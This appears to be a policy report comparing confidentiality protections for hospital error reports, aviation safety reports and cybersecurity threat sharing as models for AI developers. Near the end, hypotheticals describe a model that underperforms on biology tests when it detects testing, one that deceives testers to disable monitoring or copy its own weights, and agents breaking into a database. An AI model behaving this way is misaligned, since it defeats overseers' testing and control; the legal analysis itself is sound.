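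In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), the same court explained how hospitals could keep the privilege. If a hospital meets its state duties with separate documents, judges have no reason to look inside its safety system. If it does not, a trial judge can privately review the system's contents and release the information that state law required the hospital to record. HHS similarly suggested that year that hospitals store work product separately from records they owe to regulators.

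The conflict was harder in Florida, where the state constitution gives patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), a malpractice plaintiff asked for such records, and the hospital replied that they were work product. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the patient. It reasoned that the constitutional right was like the state recordkeeping duties that the Act leaves in place, so a hospital could not avoid it by joining a federal program. The American Medical Association's *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case* argued during the litigation that exposing the data to discovery could stifle information sharing. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review either *Tibbs* or *Charles*.

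Lower courts in Florida have since become more protective. In *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles*, Nordby (2022) wrote for an appeals court that a hospital employee's safety event report was privileged and that the Act overrode the state's constitutional right. The court asked the Florida Supreme Court to resolve the question. In *Shands Teaching Hospital v. Beylotte* (2023), the same appeals court protected a hospital's report about a visitor who had slipped and fallen, an incident unlike the medical errors that worried the Institute of Medicine.

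The most important federal ruling came from a surgeon's job discrimination case. BayCare, a Florida hospital group, dismissed Tara Loux after she made surgical errors. She asked for internal files about other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to hand over the files because it used them for internal peer review and other purposes, as well as for reporting to a patient safety organization.

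Brasher (2024) rejected that reasoning in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc*, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. He found nothing in the Act that limits the privilege to documents with a "sole purpose". A hospital may use work product internally for any purpose, including discipline, and a document can be privileged even if the hospital never reports it. BayCare had also met its duties to the state by creating separate records outside its safety database. The court had refused in 2007 to create a peer review privilege of its own, but it said judges must apply one that Congress has enacted.

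The court told the trial judge to examine each document under the correct test, rather than declaring the whole database privileged. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024) reported that the judge decided in July 2024 that BayCare could withhold the files. Brasher distinguished *Charles* because Loux, unlike the patient in that case, had no right under state law to see the records.

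Hospitals often have other protections. In an opinion by Judge Northcutt (2025), a Florida appeals court quashed two orders that would have made Tampa General Hospital produce records in a malpractice suit. The hospital had invoked the confidentiality of its peer review and quality reviews, as well as attorney-client privilege and work-product protection.

After *Clouse* and *BayCare*, a hospital with good legal advice can protect most of its analysis by keeping two sets of records. A hospital that keeps everything in one database risks losing the privilege for some of it. How much a patient can learn then depends heavily on state law, because the privilege covers less in a state that requires hospitals to record the causes of events as well as the events themselves.

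### What participating hospitals think

The best-known evidence in the program's favor comes from the Inspector General's 2019 study. The office surveyed a random sample of 598 general hospitals that treat Medicare patients, and 474 replied. It estimated that 59% of such hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of these, 97% found the work valuable, 80% thought that feedback from their organization had helped prevent later errors, and 63% thought it had made a measurable improvement.

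One hospital told the investigators that its organization had warned members about a faulty medical device, which the hospital then found and dealt with. Others praised "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong. One organization said its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them. It found that providers reluctant to submit written reports would still talk in a protected setting.

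The privilege seems to have helped attract these hospitals, since 83% called the legal protections a very important reason for joining. But more cited the chance to improve safety (94%) or to learn from the organization's analysis (87%), so the survey does not show how many would have joined without the privilege.

Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals that had not joined cited doubts about the legal protection as a factor. Even more, 97%, said joining would be redundant, and most of these hospitals already worked with some other safety body. Even among participating hospitals, 57% had difficulty deciding what counted as work product.

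All these figures measure opinions, which the HHS Office of Inspector General did not check against patients' outcomes. Hospitals that disliked the program could also leave it or never join. The survey is good evidence that many hospitals value a confidential place to discuss errors, but weaker evidence that patients are safer.

### The national database

Congress also wanted the whole country to learn from these reports, so the Act required HHS to set up a network of databases that would combine reports from different organizations after removing identifying details. In 2010 officials expected the network to be ready for hospitals' data by February 2011. HHS's contractor could receive data starting in 2012, but by 2017 it had released none to the network, because removing the identifying details also made the data much less useful. The public website opened in June 2019, almost 14 years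 after the Act passed.

Technical problems caused part of the delay. The database accepts reports only in a standard format, and 31 of the 74 organizations that answered the 2019 survey could not supply reports in that format. The format also did not suit some types of error. One organization said that as many as 80% of the events it received went into the category "other", which gives researchers very little information.

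By 2019 the database had received 1.8 million records, but three organizations had supplied 87% of them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that only three of the 44 organizations working with hospitals sent data to the database in 2022. They supplied about 200,000 reports, while one organization the investigators interviewed collects 500,000 a year.

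Some hospitals feared that HHS would punish them for the errors they disclosed, although the department cannot see identifiable reports. Organizations also had little to gain from converting their data, because the national analysis mostly gave them broad trends. The privilege removed one obstacle to sharing but gave organizations no incentive to overcome the others. The HHS agency that runs the program cannot require organizations to contribute.

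### Whether patients are safer

An increase in error reports does not show whether care has become safer. Suppose a hospital makes 100 harmful errors a year and its staff report 20 of them. If a privilege persuades them to report 40, the hospital may look more dangerous even though nothing has changed for patients. If the hospital then uses the reports to prevent 20 errors, patients are safer, but the number of reports alone would not show this. Researchers therefore need a measure of harm that does not depend on what hospitals choose to report.

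The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed patients' medical records and found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008, the year HHS issued the rule that let patient safety organizations begin work. In 2018 the figure was 25%. The patient safety organization program had not produced a large national improvement in its first decade, though harm might have been worse without it. A 2025 study concluded that the program had helped some hospitals but had "fallen short" nationally. A search of published research found few studies of the program's effectiveness.

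A privilege can help only if someone records the error. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a July 2025 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that hospitals' own reporting and monitoring systems had missed about half of the harm that reviewers found for 2018. Most of the sampled hospitals said they worked with a patient safety organization, so their staff could already report errors in confidence. Fear of lawsuits is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the missed harm.

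Compulsory reporting would not have filled the gap under the rules then in force. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report only 15 of 94 harmful events they had captured, according to Maxwell's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. (CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare.) Maxwell was also concerned that hospitals did not consistently follow the rules that applied.

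### Stronger protection and fewer reports

The most awkward finding for supporters of a privilege comes from the older state laws on peer review. For *State Medical Peer Review* (Scheutzow 1999), researchers at the University of Washington compared states by how strongly they protected peer review. They rated each state's immunity for reviewers, privilege for peer review records and confidentiality rules, and noted whether the state punished hospitals for failing to report.

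The study measured results by counting hospitals' reports to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of actions against doctors. A 1986 law requires hospitals to report when they restrict a doctor's right to practice there for more than 30 days because of poor competence or conduct. The hospitals in the study had reported 3,328 such actions. If legal protection encouraged frank reviews, states with stronger protection should have had more reports.

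*Hospital Quality Improvement* (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016) reports that they had fewer, even after adjustment for other differences between hospitals. Confidentiality laws made no difference. Reporting was higher in the three states with substantial penalties for failing to report. The pattern was similar for companies' environmental audits, where enforcement seemed to matter more than secrecy.

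The result does not prove that privilege discourages reporting. States where doctors seldom disciplined one another might have passed stronger laws to change that. The measure also counts punishments, and Scheutzow acknowledged that the best review might correct a doctor's problems before punishment was necessary. She also did not study the 2005 Act, which concerns the analysis of errors rather than decisions about a doctor's career. But her study is evidence against the claim that stronger protection reliably produces more disclosure.

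Benson and colleagues go much further and would abolish every legal protection for peer review. They argue that secrecy lets hospitals ignore their reporting duties, because nobody outside can see which decisions they should have reported. Before the Data Bank opened, officials expected hospitals to file 5,000 to 10,000 reports a year, but from 1990 to 2007 the average was about 650. By the end of 2007, 49% of registered hospitals had never filed a report. In a 1994 study of 144 rural hospitals, about a fifth had made more use of measures that didn't require a report, such as suspensions too short to be reportable.

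Benson and colleagues admit that they cannot prove secrecy is the main cause of the shortfall in reporting. The federal government could withdraw immunity from a hospital that persistently failed to report, but it had never done so, and weak enforcement could therefore explain much of the shortfall.

### Patients who want to know the cause

Injured patients and their advocates object that the Act lets hospitals hide the reasons for an injury. In 2025, advocates told the HHS Office of Inspector General that hospitals may report an event to a patient safety organization solely to keep it from the patient's family. The Office did not establish whether this happens, but said it would be contrary to the Act's purpose. Such a motive would be hard to expose after *BayCare*, because a document can be privileged even when the hospital has several uses for it.

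Benson and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with a hospital in Redding, California, where they say two heart specialists performed large numbers of unnecessary operations between 1992 and 2002. Other doctors raised alarms, but administrators and the two specialists blocked peer review. They argue that a public process would have made this much harder. The case shows that a hospital can abuse its control over its own reviews, though a privilege for review records did not prevent the review.

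Defenders of the Act reply that patients can still get the facts. Brasher pointed out that the privilege does not cover the fact that an adverse incident occurred, and that Loux could question the people who made the decisions and request other records. A hospital that quotes its protected files to defend itself may also lose the privilege over them. In the heparin case, the chart would show that the nurse gave ten times the right dose, and that may be enough for the patient to win damages.

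This reply is more convincing about what happened than about why. The patient's expert can do a new analysis, but a year or more later and without the hospital's access to staff. The chart would not mention the shared drawer or earlier complaints about the labels.

Hospitals could tell patients more than they do. The Act does not stop a hospital from explaining the facts, and it allows the release of the analysis if every provider identified in it consents. The federal government offers hospitals a method for talking openly with families after an injury, but only one of the five patient safety organizations the investigators interviewed had made it part of its work. Most of the five did not accept reports from patients, partly because they were unsure whether the privilege would cover such reports.

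### After the cuts of 2025

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the part of HHS that lists patient safety organizations and runs the national database, lost many of its staff in 2025. That March, HHS announced it would merge the agency with another office to form an Office of Strategy.

By March 2026 the agency had carried out two of the four recommendations the HHS Office of Inspector General made in 2025, according to the office's web page for *The Patient Safety Organization Program*. It had promoted ways to involve patients and had clarified the security of data sent to the national database. The two larger recommendations, to connect the program to other federal safety work and to use newer technology to combine reports, remained open, with an update due in March 2027. The agency had already said it could not afford one proposed fix, a system that would search several databases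 without moving the data.

The privilege is in a statute, so it does not depend on the agency's budget, and hospitals can keep working with organizations that receive no federal money. But the Act protects reports only if they go to an organization on the federal list, and each organization must renew its place every three years. If HHS lacked the staff to process renewals, hospitals could have nowhere to send a new analysis and keep it privileged.

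## Immunity for people who report aviation hazards

In US aviation, the oldest national protection is immunity for the person who reports. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and describes the event to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Aviation reports have much weaker protection in lawsuits than hospitals' patient safety work product, which US law keeps out of court.

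### The crash of TWA 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington. All 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early (Keller and Hooey, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 2021). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1974), which investigates US air crashes, found that the controller had issued the clearance 44 miles from the airport, on a route with no clearly defined minimum altitudes. It criticized the approach chart for showing the altitude limits poorly. It also criticized the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had known for years that pilots and controllers misunderstood some of each other's terms.

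Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash on the same approach, according to NASA. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots. But the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit group, points out that United had no way to share the warning with TWA and other airlines.

The FAA started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. It soon recognized that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so it asked NASA to act as an "honest broker" (NASA 2001). NASA has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots. NASA began accepting reports on April 15, 1976, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA agreed to pay for the system and to give people an incentive to use it, according to the ASRS newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

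### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline pilot mistakenly follows an instruction meant for another flight and climbs 600 feet above her assigned altitude. No other plane is nearby, but the controller notices. Four days later, she describes the mistake on NASA's online form.

The form includes an identification strip with her name and contact details, so that NASA's analysts can contact her if they have questions. The analysts include active and retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy.

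NASA first checks whether a report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and then alerts the FAA and anyone else who needs to know.

The analysts then combine all reports of the same event, so if the controller has also written to NASA, the two accounts become a single record. The analysts delete details that could identify anyone, classify the event and add the record to a database that the public can search. NASA also discusses hazards in monthly teleconferences and publishes a newsletter that airlines use for training. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

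### What the FAA waives

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. First, a federal regulation bars the FAA from using her report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still open a case using evidence from another source, such as the controller.

The second protection applies if it does. The FAA may still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

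- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the qualifications or competence to fly;
- the FAA has not found her guilty of another violation in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

She can use the stamped strip to prove she met the last condition. The FAA may still record a violation, so she might not be able to use the waiver again for five years, though she can keep sending reports. The waiver binds only the FAA, so a passenger could still sue her.

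Because the program excludes accidents, people are safest when they report near misses and minor mistakes. If the pilot had hit another plane, NASA would have forwarded her report with her name on it. NASA tells people not to send it accident reports. The FAA can therefore still punish the most serious events, and the NTSB investigates accidents using its own legal powers.

### Airline programs

NASA's system is useful for finding national problems, but an airline that wants to retrain a particular pilot or change a procedure needs more detail, which three other programs provide.

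Employees can report mistakes and hazards through an **Aviation Safety Action Program** (ASAP) at their company. A committee of representatives from management, the union and the FAA reviews each report and can recommend training or a new procedure. Neither the FAA nor the company can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline. The committee rejects reports that involve deliberate violations, gross negligence, crimes, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsehoods. Air traffic controllers have a similar program, and the NASA waiver does not apply to those it covers.

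In **Flight Operational Quality Assurance** (FOQA), an airline routinely analyzes data from its planes' recorders. The airline can discover that crews often land too fast at a certain airport, even if nobody reports it. The FAA will not use data from an approved program to punish the airline or its employees unless the data reveals a crime or a deliberate act.

The **Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program** protects the company. If an airline discovers that it has broken a rule by mistake, tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and agrees to a lasting fix, the FAA normally sends a letter of correction instead of seeking a fine. An airline could lose this protection if it disclosed a violation but didn't stop it. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 planes, but it kept flying them for several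 days. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine the following year.

Airlines initially worried that the public could request whatever they gave the government, and they refused to let the FAA take flight-monitoring data off their premises, according to background to a disclosure rule published by the FAA (2022). A 1996 law, reprinted by ProPublica, allows the FAA to withhold voluntarily provided safety information if releasing it would discourage people from providing more. In 2012 Congress added a section to the U.S. Code that bars the FAA from releasing such information to the public. PolicyRisk's *Limitation on Disclosure of Safety Information* lists ASAP reports and FOQA data among the material it covers. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to review and update its own disclosure rule, according to CounselStack.

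None of these laws expressly creates a privilege in a lawsuit.

| Program | Who is protected, and from whom | Safe from public-records requests? | Safe from discovery? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA's ASRS | The person who reports, from FAA penalties | The public can read the reports, but without names. | No special privilege. NASA has usually returned the names, but a pilot may have kept a copy. |
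| Airline action programs (ASAP) | Employees, from FAA penalties and company discipline | Yes, if the FAA holds the report. | Courts disagree, but most of the known rulings favor disclosure. |
| Flight-data monitoring (FOQA) | The airline and its employees, from FAA penalties | Yes, if the FAA holds the data. | No statutory privilege. |
| Voluntary disclosure | The airline, from FAA fines | Generally yes. | No statutory privilege. |

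### The Cali and Lexington rulings

Two federal judges reached opposite conclusions about whether crash victims' lawyers could obtain ASAP reports. The first case followed the crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, which killed 159 people. American refused to hand over 23 documents from its ASAP, which it had started with the FAA and its pilots' union the year before the crash.

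Marcus (1997), in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, rejected American Airlines' claim that a self-critical analysis privilege protected its ASAP reports. He reasoned that this privilege covers a company's internal reviews, whereas American had shared the reports with a regulator and a union. But he created a new, limited privilege for ASAP reports because he saw "a genuine risk of a meaningful and irreparable chill" if the plaintiffs obtained them. He also thought that denying the privilege would produce little evidence in the long run, since pilots would stop writing the reports.

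The plaintiffs suggested removing the pilots' names and keeping the reports under seal. Marcus thought pilots would still be less candid if they knew an opponent in a lawsuit might read their words. But he recognized that earlier reports might show that American had known about hazards around Cali, much as the colleague's warning in the pump case shows what the developer knew. He therefore allowed the plaintiffs to overcome the privilege if they explained specifically why they needed a report and showed that they could not get the information elsewhere. He ordered American to give him the documents so that he could review them privately if the plaintiffs did so.

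He based his prediction about pilots on statements from an American Airlines manager, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation and a manager at a pilots' association. All three had relevant experience but also an interest in protecting the program, and their statements were not a study of how pilots behave.

The second case concerned Comair Flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people. Comair argued that without a privilege the program would "wither and die". The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a national pilots' union filed briefs supporting Comair, according to Claims Journal (2008).

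Forester (2008) ruled against Comair in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Ky, August 27, 2006*. According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), he reasoned that the 1996 law was meant to stop the FAA from releasing reports to the general public, and that giving them to the plaintiffs under a confidentiality order would not make them public. He also noted that the FAA's rule, issued after the Cali decision, allowed disclosure when a court ordered it. Forester wrote that if disclosure endangered safety, Comair should ask the FAA or Congress to change the law. Federal courts in Colorado and New York had already reached similar conclusions.

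AIN (2008) reported that Comair handed over the reports the next month and that the Regional Airline Association warned that the ruling threatened the program's integrity. Forester's ruling was about discovery, but the plaintiffs also wanted to use some reports as evidence. Comair asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky to exclude four reports that the crash pilots had written about earlier events. Aviation Week's *Crash of Comair Flight 5191* says the court admitted some of the pilots' reports.

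Forester's reading fits the statute better, but Marcus's compromise might be better policy. The Flight Safety Foundation has asked Congress for a similar "qualified exception" from discovery, modeled on the one for cockpit voice recordings. Congress did not adopt it in the 2012 law, which restricts only what the FAA tells the public. Both judges sat in trial courts, so neither ruling binds other courts, and an airline still cannot be certain that its reports will stay private.

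Comair's prediction appears to have been wrong. Between February 2020 and October 2024, the program received 16,116 reports related to Reagan National Airport alone, near Washington, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Employees still had immunity from penalties, which may matter more to a pilot than whether the airline's opponents can read the report. But the number of reports doesn't show whether people became more careful about what they wrote.

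### What the reports have achieved

Reports to NASA's system grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and the total had reached half a million by 2001. Boldmethod, a website for pilots, puts the total at more than 1.5 million. In 1979 the FAA proposed to cut back the original immunity, and opponents told a House subcommittee that removing it would be "a blow against safety". Reporting still grew afterward, which suggests that a limited waiver can be enough to attract reports.

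Some reports lead NASA to issue specific warnings. In 2001, NASA listed recent alerts about oxygen panels that opened during flight, a Fokker 100 that pitched up by itself after takeoff, and a fire in the electrical box of an Airbus A300's entertainment system. It has also warned about confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana. These alerts do not show how many of the faults were fixed.

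The number of accidents the system has prevented is much harder to measure. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since the 1970s, but planes, training and air traffic control have also improved. The TWA crash also led the FAA to require equipment that warns airline crews when they are about to fly into the ground. Pilots throughout the country gained access to NASA's system at the same time, so researchers have no comparable group of US pilots who went without it.

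As with hospitals' error reports, the number of aviation reports does not show how often something happens. The penalty waiver gives people an extra reason to report a mistake when they think the FAA already knows about it. In February 2001, pilots sent 92% of the 3,065 reports, while controllers sent 52. This difference is better evidence of who uses the system than of who makes mistakes. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to count every event of a given kind, reported or not, and divide by the number of flights.

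### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. PSA Airlines was operating the jet as American Airlines Flight 5342.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. A helicopter flying along the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a plane approaching Runway 33. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for failing to review the route and act on recommendations, the helicopter crew for failing to stay clear of the jet, and the Army for failing to make its pilots aware of errors in their altimeters. The other causes it cited were an overloaded control tower and heavy reliance on pilots to see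 and avoid one another.

Investigators found many earlier signs of danger in existing records.

| Record of encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Period | Number | Yearly average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports of close calls | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports of close calls | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | 2 |
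| NASA reports of close calls | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | About 4,700 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | About 26 |

The figure 85 appears twice by coincidence. The radar count of 15,214 comes from 944,179 commercial flights, so about 1.6% of flights came that close to a helicopter. Many of these encounters may have been legal, because controllers often let pilots keep their distance by sight. Even so, the gap between the radar counts and the voluntary reports shows that the number of reports is a poor measure of how often aircraft came close.

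A true rate could also mislead. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems likely. Near Reagan, planes received these instructions 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system does not give them below about 900 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so comparing airports by this rate would have missed the most dangerous part of the approach.

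There were few voluntary reports, but they described three problems that became factors in the collision. Pilots and controllers had written to NASA about close encounters near Runway 33, helicopters above their permitted altitude, and controllers who had to handle helicopters and planes at the same time.

Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that, according to the board's analysis, nobody had acted on these warnings partly because the organizations did not share enough data. PSA could read its own pilots' reports and see combined data from other airlines, but it had no access to the radar measurements. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

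The Army knew the least. It did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, take part in the national data-sharing program or ask for the FAA's data. Pilots in the brigade that flew the helicopter filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. They gave investigators no reason, so fear of punishment is only one possible explanation.

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had access to most of the data. One of its computer systems flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that extends past the crash. The organization's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They relied on their own judgment and mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA had no standard definition of a dangerously close encounter. Price (2026), who led the investigators' work on safety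 data, noted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates of the number of encounters conflicted.

The controllers in the tower did recognize the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of the helicopter route. The group repeated the proposal in later years, but members said senior managers never properly explained why it was not adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground.

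The NTSB concluded that the Air Traffic Organization "was made aware of, and had multiple opportunities to identify" the risk of a collision. Secrecy therefore cannot explain why the organization failed to act, though secrecy limited what others could learn. The data-sharing program requires the NTSB to get an executive board's approval before receiving or publishing the program's data.

Protection from punishment seems to have worked only partly. Controllers had filed about 40 voluntary reports a year about the airport, and they told investigators they felt comfortable doing so. But some other FAA employees feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she retired. Immunity for reports does not necessarily protect an employee who keeps objecting after managers reject a warning.

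The NTSB recommended that the FAA define what counts as a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved. Radar records do not depend on voluntary reports, so publishing them should not discourage anyone from reporting. On March 14, 2025, six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the part of the helicopter route near the airport from its charts.

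## Protection for sharing cybersecurity threats

CISA 2015 gives companies that warn one another about hackers an antitrust exemption much like the one the Schiff–Banks bill would give AI developers. The Act is old enough for researchers to study whether companies shared more once they had the exemption. Congress has also let the Act lapse twice, so researchers can study what companies do without it.

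### From guidance to a statute

In the late 1990s, US industries began to set up information sharing and analysis centers, where banks, for example, could warn one another about attacks. But some companies held back because their lawyers told them sharing information with competitors could raise antitrust concerns.

In their April 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure companies that antitrust law is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

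The antitrust agencies said they would apply the rule of reason. They would first consider the purpose of an exchange, which is almost always to protect networks. Next they would look at the information shared. A typical warning contains a signature (a string of data that identifies a piece of malicious software) or the internet address behind an attack, and neither reveals anything about prices or business plans. Finally, they would ask whether the exchange could help companies raise prices or reduce output, which they thought unlikely. They added that the answer always depends on the facts, and that companies could still violate antitrust law if they used an exchange as a cover for price fixing.

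Lawrence called the 2014 statement redundant in *Soft on Crime*. The statement largely repeated what the Justice Department had said when it cleared the electricity industry's program in 2000. It also could not stop a customer or a state from suing, and it did not help companies that were more worried about privacy claims, public-records requests or their own regulators. Congress addressed all of these worries in CISA 2015, which became law on December 18 of that year.

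### What the Act covers

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code (2017) defines a cyber threat indicator as information necessary to describe or identify, for example, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, a method of tricking a user into letting an attacker in, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is a technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filter that blocks a malicious address. The term excludes measures that damage somebody else's system without permission.

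The threat must be an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI and that some observers want Congress to expand the definitions.

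Suppose an intruder tricks an employee of a frontier developer into revealing a password and copies the weights of the company's newest model. The developer sends four rivals the intruder's internet addresses, a copy of the fake login page and a description of the stolen files. This alert clearly qualifies, because the weights are information stored on a computer system and the theft harms their confidentiality. The definition also expressly includes descriptions of stolen information.

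Suppose that nobody has broken in, but the developer discovers that its model gives worse answers to questions about dangerous biology when it detects a safety test, so its testers have underestimated what it can do. A warning about this would probably not qualify, because the model has not attacked any system or the information on it. The developer's lawyers could argue that the test is a security control, which the model has defeated. But the Act defines a security control as something that protects a system or its information from unauthorized efforts to harm them, and a biology test does not do that.

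The developer would have a better argument if the model had deceived its testers to switch off monitoring software or copy its own weights to another server. The monitoring software would be a security control, and the definitions don't require the attacker to be a person. A description of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's database would probably qualify for the same reason.

Only part of the pump report would qualify. The hospital's read-only setting was a security control, so the engineer's explanation of the faulty permission check probably describes a security vulnerability. The developer could send that explanation to its rivals under the Act while it remains in force. The Act would not cover the colleague's warning in the spring or the recommendation to hold back the next release, because nobody needs either to understand the fault.

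Distillation is harder to classify. The Act excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", and a lab that only broke a developer's rules against copying might fall within that exclusion. The case for coverage would be stronger if the lab had used fraudulent accounts. This uncertainty may help explain why the sponsors of the 2026 bill named distillation explicitly.

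### The protections

Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat before sharing an indicator. It can review each indicator or use software to remove the information. In the stolen-weights case, the developer would delete the name of the employee who gave away the password unless rivals needed it to recognize the attack. The duty covers only information that the company knows to be personal when it shares the indicator, so it should not lose the Act's protection over an honest oversight.

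Courts must promptly dismiss any suit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the Act allows. This immunity does not cover the underlying incident. If the intruder had also taken customers' records, the customers could still sue the developer for failing to protect the records, but not for warning its rivals. The Act also creates no duty to act on a warning, so a company can accept warnings without fear that the Act will make it liable for ignoring one.

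A company that shares an indicator electronically with the federal government must normally use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to keep this immunity. Follow-up messages and messages to the company's own regulator are exceptions. A developer that emailed its alert only to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, might therefore lose the immunity.

The antitrust exemption lets private companies exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another prevent or investigate an attack, without violating federal antitrust law or state laws consistent with it. Unlike the Schiff–Banks bill, the Act does not require this to be their only purpose. But under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section, the Act does not permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning".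 If the developer told its rivals when it had planned to release the stolen model, the exemption would not cover that part of the message.

The remaining protections mostly concern information that a company gives to the government. A company does not waive privilege or lose trade secret protection by sending an indicator to the federal government. The U.S. Code contains no such rule for an indicator sent to a rival, so the usual law of waiver applies. However, the rival must obey any lawful restrictions the sender places on the information, which helps the sender keep a trade secret.

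Federal agencies must also withhold the information from the public, with no discretion to release it, which is stronger protection than Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act gives. State and local agencies that receive indicators must follow a similar rule.

Finally, federal and state governments may not use information submitted to the federal government to regulate a company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them. They may use it to develop cybersecurity rules, to respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The restriction on regulation and enforcement covers only lawful activities, so it might not protect a developer whose poor security had broken the law.

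The Act preserves existing privileges but does not create one for a company's own files, so the injured patient's lawyers could still demand the engineer's report from the developer. The Congressional Research Service describes the Act more broadly, as protecting information from disclosure in court proceedings.

### The government's automated system

DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the Act, runs Automated Indicator Sharing, the main government system for sharing these indicators. The system began in 2016, is free and voluntary, and passes indicators directly between participants' computers. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

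| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | — |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

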